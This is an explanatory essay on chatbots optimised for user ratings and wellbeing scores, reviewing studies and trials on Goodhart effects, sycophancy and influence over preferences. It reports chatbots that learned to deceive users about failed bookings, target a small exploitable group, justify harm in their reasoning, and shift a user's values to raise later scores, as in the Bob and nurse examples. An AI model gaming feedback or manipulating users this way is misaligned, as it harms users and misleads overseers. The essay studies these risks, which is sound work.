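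Suppose people care equally about their friendships and their savings, but friendships count for 80% of their life satisfaction answers and savings for 20%. One programme improves friendships by 1 point, which raises the score by 0.8 and wellbeing, weighted by people's own priorities, by 0.5. Another improves savings by 2 points, which raises the score by 0.4 and wellbeing by 1.0. A government that maximises the score picks the friendship programme and forgoes half of the possible gain in wellbeing. If it pays for that programme by cancelling an equally effective existing savings programme, the score rises by 0.4 (0.8 minus 0.4) and wellbeing falls by 0.5 (0.5 minus 1.0).

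Before anyone pursues the score, this flaw may hardly show, because the things that are good for people often improve together.

The evidence that life satisfaction questions give some things the wrong weight comes from hypothetical choices. In a 2012 study by Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones, people were more likely to choose a higher-income option than to expect that it would make them happier or more satisfied. The researchers infer that the survey questions underweight what money buys. Someone who favours life satisfaction as a goal could reply that people overrate money and choose badly. Benjamin and his colleagues say that the pattern persists in conditions where other explanations are less plausible, but choices alone seem unlikely to show whether the questions or the choices are mistaken.

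The argument is stronger for education and foreign aid, because much of their benefit comes later in people's lives or goes to foreigners. People's ratings of their own lives today can't be expected to include it. A companion chatbot could do similar damage by encouraging users to skip an evening class and relax, which might raise this month's ratings but lower next year's income.

### Choosing the best of a hundred versions

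Even if the question covers every aspect of wellbeing, the score of the winning version can overstate its benefit. The size of the overstatement depends on how much the versions differ in their real effects on wellbeing and how much they differ in their effects on answers alone.

Take the developer's hundred versions and measure each against the average version. Suppose their true effects on users' wellbeing have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, their effects on answers alone have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two are independent and normally distributed. A version's score is the sum of the two effects. The part of a high score that is likely to be real is then the share of the variance that comes from true effects:

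*expected true effect = score × 0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.3²) = score × 0.1*

So only a tenth of the winner's measured gain is likely to be real.

| Versions compared | Winner's expected score | Real part | Part in answers alone | Real gain if the developer could choose by true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

When there is only one version of the system, any effect it has on users' answers but not on their wellbeing is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the score is right on average. Using the score as a target biases it upward. If the highest-scoring of a hundred versions is chosen, its score overstates its benefit by about 0.7 points, and there is roughly a one in five chance that its users are worse off than users of the average version.

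Testing on more users barely helps. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the developer tests each version on 400 users, random error lowers the share of the winner's gain that reflects a real improvement in wellbeing from 10% to about 9%. Testing each version on 40,000 users brings the share back to 10%, but adding more users cannot raise it further. The winning version does make people give higher answers, so repeating the test on new users would reproduce the whole gain.

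*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a statistician can correct for it. A developer who knew the two standard deviations could divide the winner's score by ten. This would give a better estimate, but the developer would still choose the same version, because dividing every score by ten doesn't change the ranking. To choose better, the developer needs a score on which the versions differ less in how they affect answers without affecting wellbeing. If the standard deviation of those effects fell from 0.3 to 0.1, half of the winner's gain would be real.

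The figures 0.1 and 0.3 are illustrative, and the normal distribution is a fairly favourable assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. When the goal and the error are both normal, stricter selection keeps helping, though by less and less. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme true effects (a heavy-tailed error), stricter selection can make things worse. As a rough rule for heavy tails, they suggest that selecting more narrowly than the top 49% is risky even when the measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9. In the chatbot example the correlation is only 0.32.

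Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. With light tails the result stays much the same, and they give a heavy-tailed example in which optimising too hard again does harm. When extreme true effects are more common than extreme errors, optimisation stays useful, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign.

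Nobody seems to have measured which case applies to chatbots and wellbeing. Errors could plausibly have the heavier tail, because a chatbot can rarely transform someone's life, while an appeal to the user's affection just before the question might move the answer by several points. The 0 to 10 scale does limit how far an answer can move.

### Training on simulated users

A hundred versions is a small search compared with reinforcement learning, which companies often use to train language models. It repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever responses earned higher ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what this training does when harmful responses can earn some of those ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

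The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards responses that users liked and away from those they disliked, then ran another. About 128,000 opening situations covered four settings: users talked through a personal problem, asked for help with a booking that then failed, asked for advice on a risky choice, or asked about politics. The researchers varied the model, the safeguards and the share of "gameable" users, who would reward a harmful response.

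When all users were gameable, the chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely done so outside the advice setting. It learned to endorse users' harmful wishes, conceal failed bookings and leave out the drawbacks of risky choices. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times as large, developed similar behaviour.

In the setting about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users gameable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about their personalities, and it behaved harmfully with them and appropriately with nearly everyone else. This would barely show in an average. If 2% of a companion chatbot's users gave answers two points too high, the average would rise by 0.04. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users) also missed the problem,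 since the trained model's scores matched those of the original.

The safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful responses as good for the user's wellbeing, which might have reassured a developer who read the reasoning.

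These results depend on how the researchers set up the simulated users. Their instructions led some users to reward harmful responses, and they describe the setup for risky choices as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training can find and exploit such ratings where they exist, but can't show how many real people give them. The simulated users also rated conversations rather than their lives, and had no lives that could improve or worsen. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two, so the experiments provide no evidence about slow influence over months, which would matter most for life satisfaction.

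### Chatbots trained on real ratings

Meta has tried something similar on real users. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a model trained to predict which replies would get hearts. Across ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained directly to win hearts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. Hearts also seemed to be a meaningful signal, because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

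The researchers then added predicted hearts to the training reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three chatbots, trained with no weight, a light weight and a heavy weight on hearts, on at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the light weight and by 28% with the heavy weight. Helpfulness scores, from a separate model trained on paid annotators' judgements, fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

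Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Chatbots trained to earn hearts learned to say goodbye more often. The word appeared in 0.72% of replies when hearts were not part of the reward, 2.0% when they had a light weight, and 2.8% when they had a heavy weight. The chatbot trained with the heavy weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still writing. Both heart-trained chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in emotional conversations such as role-play, relationship support and companionship, which is discouraging for anyone training a companion chatbot this way.

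On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small trial suggested users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' ratings, a decision it now calls wrong. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

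The thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause, because the update combined several changes, including to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI describes its diagnosis as early. Their role in the launch is clearer, because OpenAI says that users' approval outweighed the testers' concerns. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably an improvement, since users will have had time to find out whether the advice was good. But long-term satisfaction is also self-reported, so training on it raises the same problem.

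Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggest that other companies would face the same problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than usual. Some kinds of conversation in which the harm seemed to have already happened received fewer, so users may notice some of the harm once it occurs. These data can't show what training on the ratings would do.

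Trials with human users, discussed in the next section, give mixed results on whether flattery wins approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to two alternatives. But Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that added sycophancy did not raise ratings above those of an ordinary chatbot.

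### Is a gamed score still better than engagement?

A supporter of wellbeing targets could accept all this and ask what companies should use instead. Many already optimise engagement, such as clicks and time spent, which has its own side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated social media audiences, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. A wellbeing target might still lead to better products than an engagement target, even if systems game it a little.

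The selection arithmetic supports this reply. Choosing among a hundred versions by life satisfaction score led to a real gain of 0.08 points. Choosing by an engagement measure that correlated at 0.1 with the true effects would lead to a gain of about 0.025, and choosing by one with a negative correlation would make users worse off. A company can therefore be right to choose by a score even when nine tenths of the measured gain is not real, as long as it doesn't report that gain as an improvement in people's lives.

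This works only while the company optimises gently, and Meta's trial gives some idea of how quickly the side effects can grow. With the light weight, each 1% gain in hearts came with a drop of about 0.4% in the helpfulness score. Between the light and heavy weights, each further 1% gain came with a drop of about 0.7%. Han and colleagues saw no obvious gaming with the light weight, yet goodbyes had already nearly tripled. A company that eases off only once gaming is obvious will probably act too late.

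None of these studies compares a wellbeing target with an engagement target on the same system, so they can't show which is better for users. El and Zou's disinformation figure and Meta's helpfulness figure measure different things in different settings. The two kinds of target also overlap, since users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using Meta AI.

Making a wellbeing score the target also weakens it as a check on the product. A company that optimises time spent can still ask users how their lives are going and may discover that the product is making them miserable. The product may influence those answers too, but the company hasn't selected it for that effect. Once the company trains or selects its chatbot on those answers, a high average is no longer much evidence that users are better off, and the company needs another way to find out.

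## Feeling better after a conversation and being better off later

Randomised trials are one way to find out, and several trials of chatbots have appeared since early 2025. Many collect more than one kind of report from the same people, and the reports often conflict.

For example, a user of the companion chatbot might tell it about an argument with her sister. The chatbot replies that anyone would feel hurt, she puts a heart on the reply, and by the end of the conversation she feels calmer. Three weeks later she and her sister still aren't speaking, and she rates her life a 6, the same as before. The heart shows that she liked the reply, the calm is her mood just after use, and the 6 is her rating of her life some weeks later. A company could cite the heart or the calm as evidence that its chatbot improves people's lives, though by her own account her life is no better.

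Companies have far more data on approval than on later wellbeing. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that ratings of single replies are easy to collect and train on. Benefits that take weeks to appear require follow-up surveys, and even then it is hard to tell which of several hundred replies caused them. They want providers to offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Such a mode would be unnecessary if the replies that people liked also left them better off, so it matters how much the three reports differ in practice.

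### The same people, asked three ways

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, collected all three reports in one trial. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They controlled the warmth by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity or subtracting it.

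| Report | When participants gave it | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: engaging (0–100) | After each conversation | +7.4 points |
| Approval: likeable (0–100) | After each conversation | +5.4 points |
| Approval: helpful (0–100) | After each conversation | +0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Mood, adjusted for mood beforehand | Just after each conversation | +2.5 points |
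| Emotional health | After four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | After four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Emotional health combines standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. Social health combines loneliness with contact with friends and family.

The approval figures are averages over the month, so they don't show change over time. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions while others grew to like the cold ones. The mood advantage also faded. A company that compared the versions only on first conversations would overestimate the long-run engagement advantage of warmth nearly threefold.

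Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100), and this difference grew over the month. They were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of all participants, and the researchers estimate one more such case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. So continued use is poor evidence of benefit, even when users are free to stop.

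The emotional health result is also evidence about whether fondness for a chatbot influenced the answers. People with warm versions were more attached, so if fondness inflated wellbeing scores, they should have scored higher. They didn't, and the interval allows a difference of at most 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2. Either fondness had almost no effect on these questionnaires, or it inflated the scores enough to hide a real loss of about the same size. The first seems likelier. But the questions came in surveys at the start and end of the study, and nobody had trained the chatbot to raise the scores, so the result is less reassuring about a company whose chatbot asks the question itself.

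The trial can't show whether a month of chatting was better than no chatting, because everyone in it had a chatbot. A second group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the questionnaires a month later, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. They did randomise the topic, and people who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations, interval 0.01 to 0.11). The emotional conversations had been more engaging at the first session.

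### What flattery does to ratings

Sycophancy is an obvious way for a chatbot to earn approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a preference for a sycophantic chatbot after conversations of only three turns each. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

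In another of the paper's studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for recognising their strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations), for understanding and care (0.54) and for leaving them certain about what to do (0.39). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. A thumbs-up combines all of these into one signal, so a developer who trains on it can't tell whether users got better advice or only felt better about themselves.

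The paper's main study tracked later effects in 1,400 American adults over three weeks in early 2026. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about unwise things they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Flattery should do the most damage in such cases, so the study may overstate its effect in ordinary use.

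After each conversation, people using the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and found it more helpful than people using the other two chatbots did. Over the three weeks, the three styles did not differ in their effect on affective wellbeing. But the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its social life than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), even though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

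Participants seem more likely to have rated their friendships lower because their standards changed than because they tailored their answers. People who get instant understanding from a chatbot may start to find their friends slow, and rate the same friendships lower. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Participants did not know which style of chatbot they had, so they could hardly have fitted their answers to a theory about sycophancy, and wanting to please the chatbot gave them no obvious reason to mark down their friends.

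If that is right, the chatbot influenced the answers in a direction that no company would choose. It is unclear how much worse off these people were. Enjoying one's friends less is a loss in itself, but the friendships may have been as good as ever. The finding needs to be replicated, because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The comparison also covers only different chatbots, because people without one did not complete the weekly surveys.

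Ratings can rise without any extra flattery. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user built from a long survey, and a third had neither. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose by 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations with each session. They rose about equally for all three versions, although people clearly noticed the personalisation.

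Familiarity, better advice or more interesting topics later in the week could each explain that rise. The trial can't separate these explanations because it had no group without a chatbot. It also provides little evidence about whether anybody benefited. Among its main results, the closest to a wellbeing outcome is people's confidence in their ability to cope, which did not differ between versions. The researchers did find a mismatch between what people reported and what they did. The rate at which people disclosed personal information, measured by counting details in their messages, grew faster for those whose chatbot had a memory than for those with the plain version, but they reported no more disclosure than anyone else.

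### Advice that people follow

In the trials so far, people felt good in the moment but were no better off later. Advice about a real problem can instead lower mood. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Everyone completed wellbeing questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined each set of answers into a single score, on which one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

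Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Yet 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed it.

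Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up than those who didn't. The difference was 0.17 in the control group, where people had discussed their hobbies, so the first result doesn't show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who take advice may be more motivated to change their lives anyway. They also raise the possibility of a demand effect, in which the same people report following the advice and feeling better because they think the researchers expect both.

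Comparing two kinds of conversation with the same chatbot is a good defence against demand effects. Both groups had the same reasons to please the researchers or be polite about the chatbot, so these largely cancel out. If anything, people who had received help with a problem had more reason to report an improvement, so a demand effect is unlikely to explain the lack of one. However, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Reported wellbeing rose in both groups and fell back within weeks. The rise might have been a small real benefit, a demand effect or the result of 20 pleasant minutes.

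The advice came from a single conversation, and most of the problems were not severe. A chatbot that helped with the same problem for months might do better. There is a slight hint of this in the trial. Wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher when the model had background information about the person than when it had none, but this only brought those people level with the people who had talked about hobbies.

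### Loneliness with and without a chatbot

Companion chatbots are meant to provide company, so loneliness is a fairer test of them than general wellbeing. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. The students chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, texted a fellow student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. They completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15.

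According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam, a chatbot, than after journaling, but chatting with Sam reduced their loneliness no more than journaling did. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people also need the chance to give support, which a chatbot can't offer.

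Students knew whether they were texting a person and could easily guess which activity was supposed to reduce loneliness, so the 9% could include a demand effect. But they could also have guessed that a caring chatbot was supposed to help, and they did not report that it did. Texting a stranger daily for two weeks also gives a student more human contact than the other two activities, which could directly affect answers to the questions. The researchers caution that students have many chances to meet people and that more isolated people might benefit more from a chatbot.

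A larger trial by MIT and OpenAI is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned participants to nine groups, combining text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly overall, and people socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

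The differences between the groups were small. People who used voice chatbots ended up less lonely than people who used text, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and people assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own, by a similar amount. These figures also adjust for how long people talked each day. The voice chatbots led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day for the two voices, against 4.4 for text), so the adjustment may remove part of the effect of voice that the trial set out to measure.

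The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not assign anyone to heavy use, so someone whose month went badly may have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot for that reason.

Taking AI away from people who already use it avoids some of these problems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They paid 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common assistants and detected messages people sent through ChatGPT on other devices.

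The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations during the two weeks and 0.16 at a follow-up two weeks later. They also reported more in-person contact. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not differ significantly from the other group's at either point.

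The researchers had everyone give up AI for at least a day, partly to guard against demand effects. Both groups had signed up for the same kind of study and answered the same surveys. But people who were paid an $80 bonus to give up AI for two weeks knew they had made the bigger change, and the daily questions about how many people they had spoken to offered a clue about what the researchers hoped to find. An effect of 0.10 is small enough for this to matter, since even mild hints produced a difference of about that size in experiments by de Quidt and colleagues.

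The unchanged mood reports count somewhat against a demand effect, because participants who wanted the study to succeed would probably have reported feeling better in general. A comparison of reported and recorded AI use is inconclusive. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations), but ChatGPT's own records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference. One would expect this mismatch if people were giving the answer that suited the study, but the records are so noisy that they could have missed a real drop of that size.

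Dropout is also a concern, because 26% of the one-day group had left by the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Suppose those who left the one-day group would have ended up 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, while dropouts from the two-week group resembled those who stayed. Including the missing people would then lower the one-day group's average loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations (0.26 × 0.4), and the effect during the two weeks would disappear. But 0.4 would be a large difference, and an analysis that adjusted for known differences between leavers and stayers gave results similar to the main analysis. The effect is probably real, but a single trial with a result this small doesn't establish it.

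A few weeks may also be too short to see how chatbots affect people's lives. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on users of the companion service Character.AI who were surveyed twice, about a year apart. Those who kept relying on companions had lower wellbeing, apparently because they had less contact with other people. The study covers a more realistic period than the trials do, but its evidence about cause is much weaker, because nobody was assigned to use companions and only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

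### Trials that found lasting benefits

Chatbots built to treat mental illness have better results. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, one such chatbot designed at Dartmouth College. The researchers assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by over 0.8 standard deviations more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group, and the advantage remained at eight weeks.

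This effect is much larger than any in the trials of general-purpose chatbots, for several possible reasons. Therabot offers structured treatment, and its users had clinical symptoms, so they had more room to improve than a cross-section of the public. They also knew they were getting treatment, while the people on the waiting list knew they were getting none. If that knowledge added as much as it did in the mostly acupuncture trials reviewed by Hróbjartsson and colleagues (0.56 standard deviations), about 0.3 would remain, which would still be worthwhile. A comparison with another chatbot, like the one about hobbies, would better show how much of the improvement comes from the treatment. Luettgau and colleagues note that researchers have not yet agreed on how well mental health chatbots work in the long run.

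### Why a gap does not show manipulation

A gap between mood after a conversation and later wellbeing does not show that a chatbot manipulated anyone. Harmless things, such as a hot bath or a phone call to a friend, often cheer people up for an evening but have no effect a month later. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average. So little conversation was unlikely to improve their lives much, however honest and kind the chatbot was.

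A conversation can also make someone feel worse at first and leave them better off later. Anderson and colleagues give the example of athletes who feel discomfort in training and are glad of it afterwards. A chatbot that asked the user whether she had been unfair to her sister might lower her mood that evening and lead to a reconciliation. It would score lower on approval or mood than the one that told her anyone would feel hurt.

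Whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works or what it aims at, and none of these trials measured either well enough to settle the question. The sycophancy study comes closest, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the chatbot agree with people. But it found that people felt better after each conversation and showed no gain in affective wellbeing, and a chatbot that was just good company could equally have produced that result.

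Nor would a chatbot be in the clear if all three reports rose together, since it might have persuaded its users to want less.

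## Defining non-influence by comparison with a world without the system

Anyone who claims that a chatbot persuaded its users to want less is also making a claim about what they would have wanted without it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence through this comparison. A system has influenced a person if their cognitive state develops at all differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. A person's cognitive state is everything in them that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

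### The definition

The definition uses a model of one system and one person over a series of steps, which could be weeks. Each week the world is in some state and the person is in some cognitive state, θ (theta). The system's action may change both by the following week. The score the person gives each week depends on θ, so the same person can score the same events differently at different times. Engineers usually train AI systems as if the scoring never changed. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption and call their model a dynamic reward Markov decision process ("reward" is the engineers' word for the score).

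In symbols, a system influences a person if

*P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | system) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing)*

Here θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θ₁ is their state a week later, and P gives the probability of each possible sequence of states. Non-influence means the two sides are equal. People change for reasons unrelated to the system, such as aging or falling in love, and this doesn't count as influence because it happens on both sides.

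For a companion chatbot, a randomised control group gives a rough estimate of what would happen without the chatbot. Suppose 30 out of 100 control group members lose interest in getting promoted over six months, and 45 out of 100 chatbot users do. If chance can't explain the gap, the chatbot has influenced its users, even though nobody can say which of them would have stayed interested without it.

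This definition of influence covers far more than persuasion. A chatbot influences a user if it suggests joining a choir and singing cheers her up, or if it keeps crashing and puts her in a bad mood. The change counts whether it raised the system's score or was a side effect. Carroll and colleagues don't assume that influence is bad, and point out that it is the main selling point of some products.

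The definition compares probabilities, so it also misses influence that leaves the overall distribution unchanged. If 30% of the control group end up not wanting a promotion, a chatbot could pick 30 of its 100 users at random, talk them out of wanting one and keep the other 70 keen. The distribution would match the control group's, so the chatbot would count as having no influence.

For measuring wellbeing, the bigger difficulty is that the definition is so broad. Moods are part of a cognitive state, so a system that leaves cognitive states as they would have been can't make anyone feel better. It could perhaps raise life satisfaction by improving people's circumstances, but people with better jobs and more friends tend to be more cheerful, which is also a change in their cognitive states. An evaluator presumably wants a narrower condition, under which people's standards and their wish to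 please stay as they would have been but their moods and circumstances can improve.

Carroll and colleagues leave open what should count as a change in a person's scoring. They note that current methods of inferring people's preferences from their feedback mix lasting preferences with biases, passing moods and hunger, and that separating these takes value judgements as well as better statistics. Evaluators face the same problem when separating recalibration from real improvement.

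### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

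Suppose the system tries to get the highest total from the scores Bob gives at the time.

| Steps | Total if the system always shows conspiracy theories | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The system loses 100 in the first step because ordinary Bob is still doing the scoring. The second step cancels that loss, and from the third step on the system does better by influencing him. Bob ends up satisfied and would sincerely say so.

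The same thing can happen with a weekly life satisfaction question. Suppose a user wants to train as a nurse and rates her life a 6, and would have kept giving that rating without the chatbot. The chatbot starts telling her that ambition isn't worth the trouble. This discourages her in the first week, and she answers 5. Then she comes to agree, stops applying for courses and answers 7 every week. Compared with a steady 6, her total is one point behind after one week, level after two and ahead from the third. After 26 weeks it is 24 points ahead, and her average is 6.9. If she had kept the standards she started with, she would have answered 5 in all 26 weeks.

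An evaluator who surveys her only in January and July will see a rise from 6 to 7 and miss the 5, the only answer in which she objected to what the chatbot was doing.

Somebody who trusts current scores could accept the result for Bob and argue that, if he really does gain 100 at every step for years, perhaps the system benefited him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument needs two disputed assumptions: that a life's value is the sum of its moments, and that 100 from one version of Bob is worth as much as 100 from another. In surveys, recalibration violates the second assumption.

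They also consider the objection that if ordinary Bob minded so much, he should have given a score much lower than −100, to make up for all the years ahead. But the altered Bob could then raise his own scores in response, ordinary Bob could lower his again, and the two would never settle on any numbers.

An example in the paper's appendix makes a stronger case against adding up current scores, because it doesn't depend on whether conspiracy theorists are good judges of their own lives. A person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the same person scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both before and after, the person prefers being left alone by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving the person alone gives a total of 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping gives 45 (0 + 20 + 25). The system gets a higher total by acting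 against the person's preference, because its influence raises the scores they give to both options.

### Whose report should count

The system could instead use the scores of some other version of Bob. The table lists the main options and what each means for Bob over three steps. In the formulas, *r(xₜ, θ)* is the score that Bob in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step *t*, θₙ is his state after the last step, and Σ sums over all steps.

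| Whose report counts | What the system maximises | Always showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | Σ r(xₜ, θₜ) | 100 | 30 |
| Earlier self | Σ r(xₜ, θ₀) | −300 | 30 |
| Final self | Σ r(xₜ, θₙ) | 300 | 30 |
| The self he would have become anyway | Σ r(xₜ, θₜ under doing nothing), averaged over the possible states | −300 | 30 |
| A privileged self, θ* | Σ r(xₜ, θ*) | −300 if θ* is ordinary Bob, 300 if altered Bob | 30 or −300 |
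| All selves at once | No single total: Σ r(xₜ, θ) must be at least as high as under doing nothing for every θ he could reach | −300 and 300 | 30 and −300 |

People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which is a reason to judge the system by the final self. But this standard doesn't restrain the system's influence, because the only person who scores it is the one it has already changed. Even one step of conspiracy theories leads to a higher score (100 against 10). Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which people rate a response after it may already have persuaded them.

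The then-test, in which people re-rate their past by today's standards, has the same weakness. It puts both ratings on one scale, but in this case that scale is the altered Bob's. He would rate his old life −100 and his present life 100, a gain of 200, while an ordinary before-and-after comparison would show a gain of only 90, from 10 to 100.

Judging the system by Bob's earlier preferences protects him only if he starts out as his ordinary self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one and to draw him back if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because he may repeat the answer that keeps him locked in.

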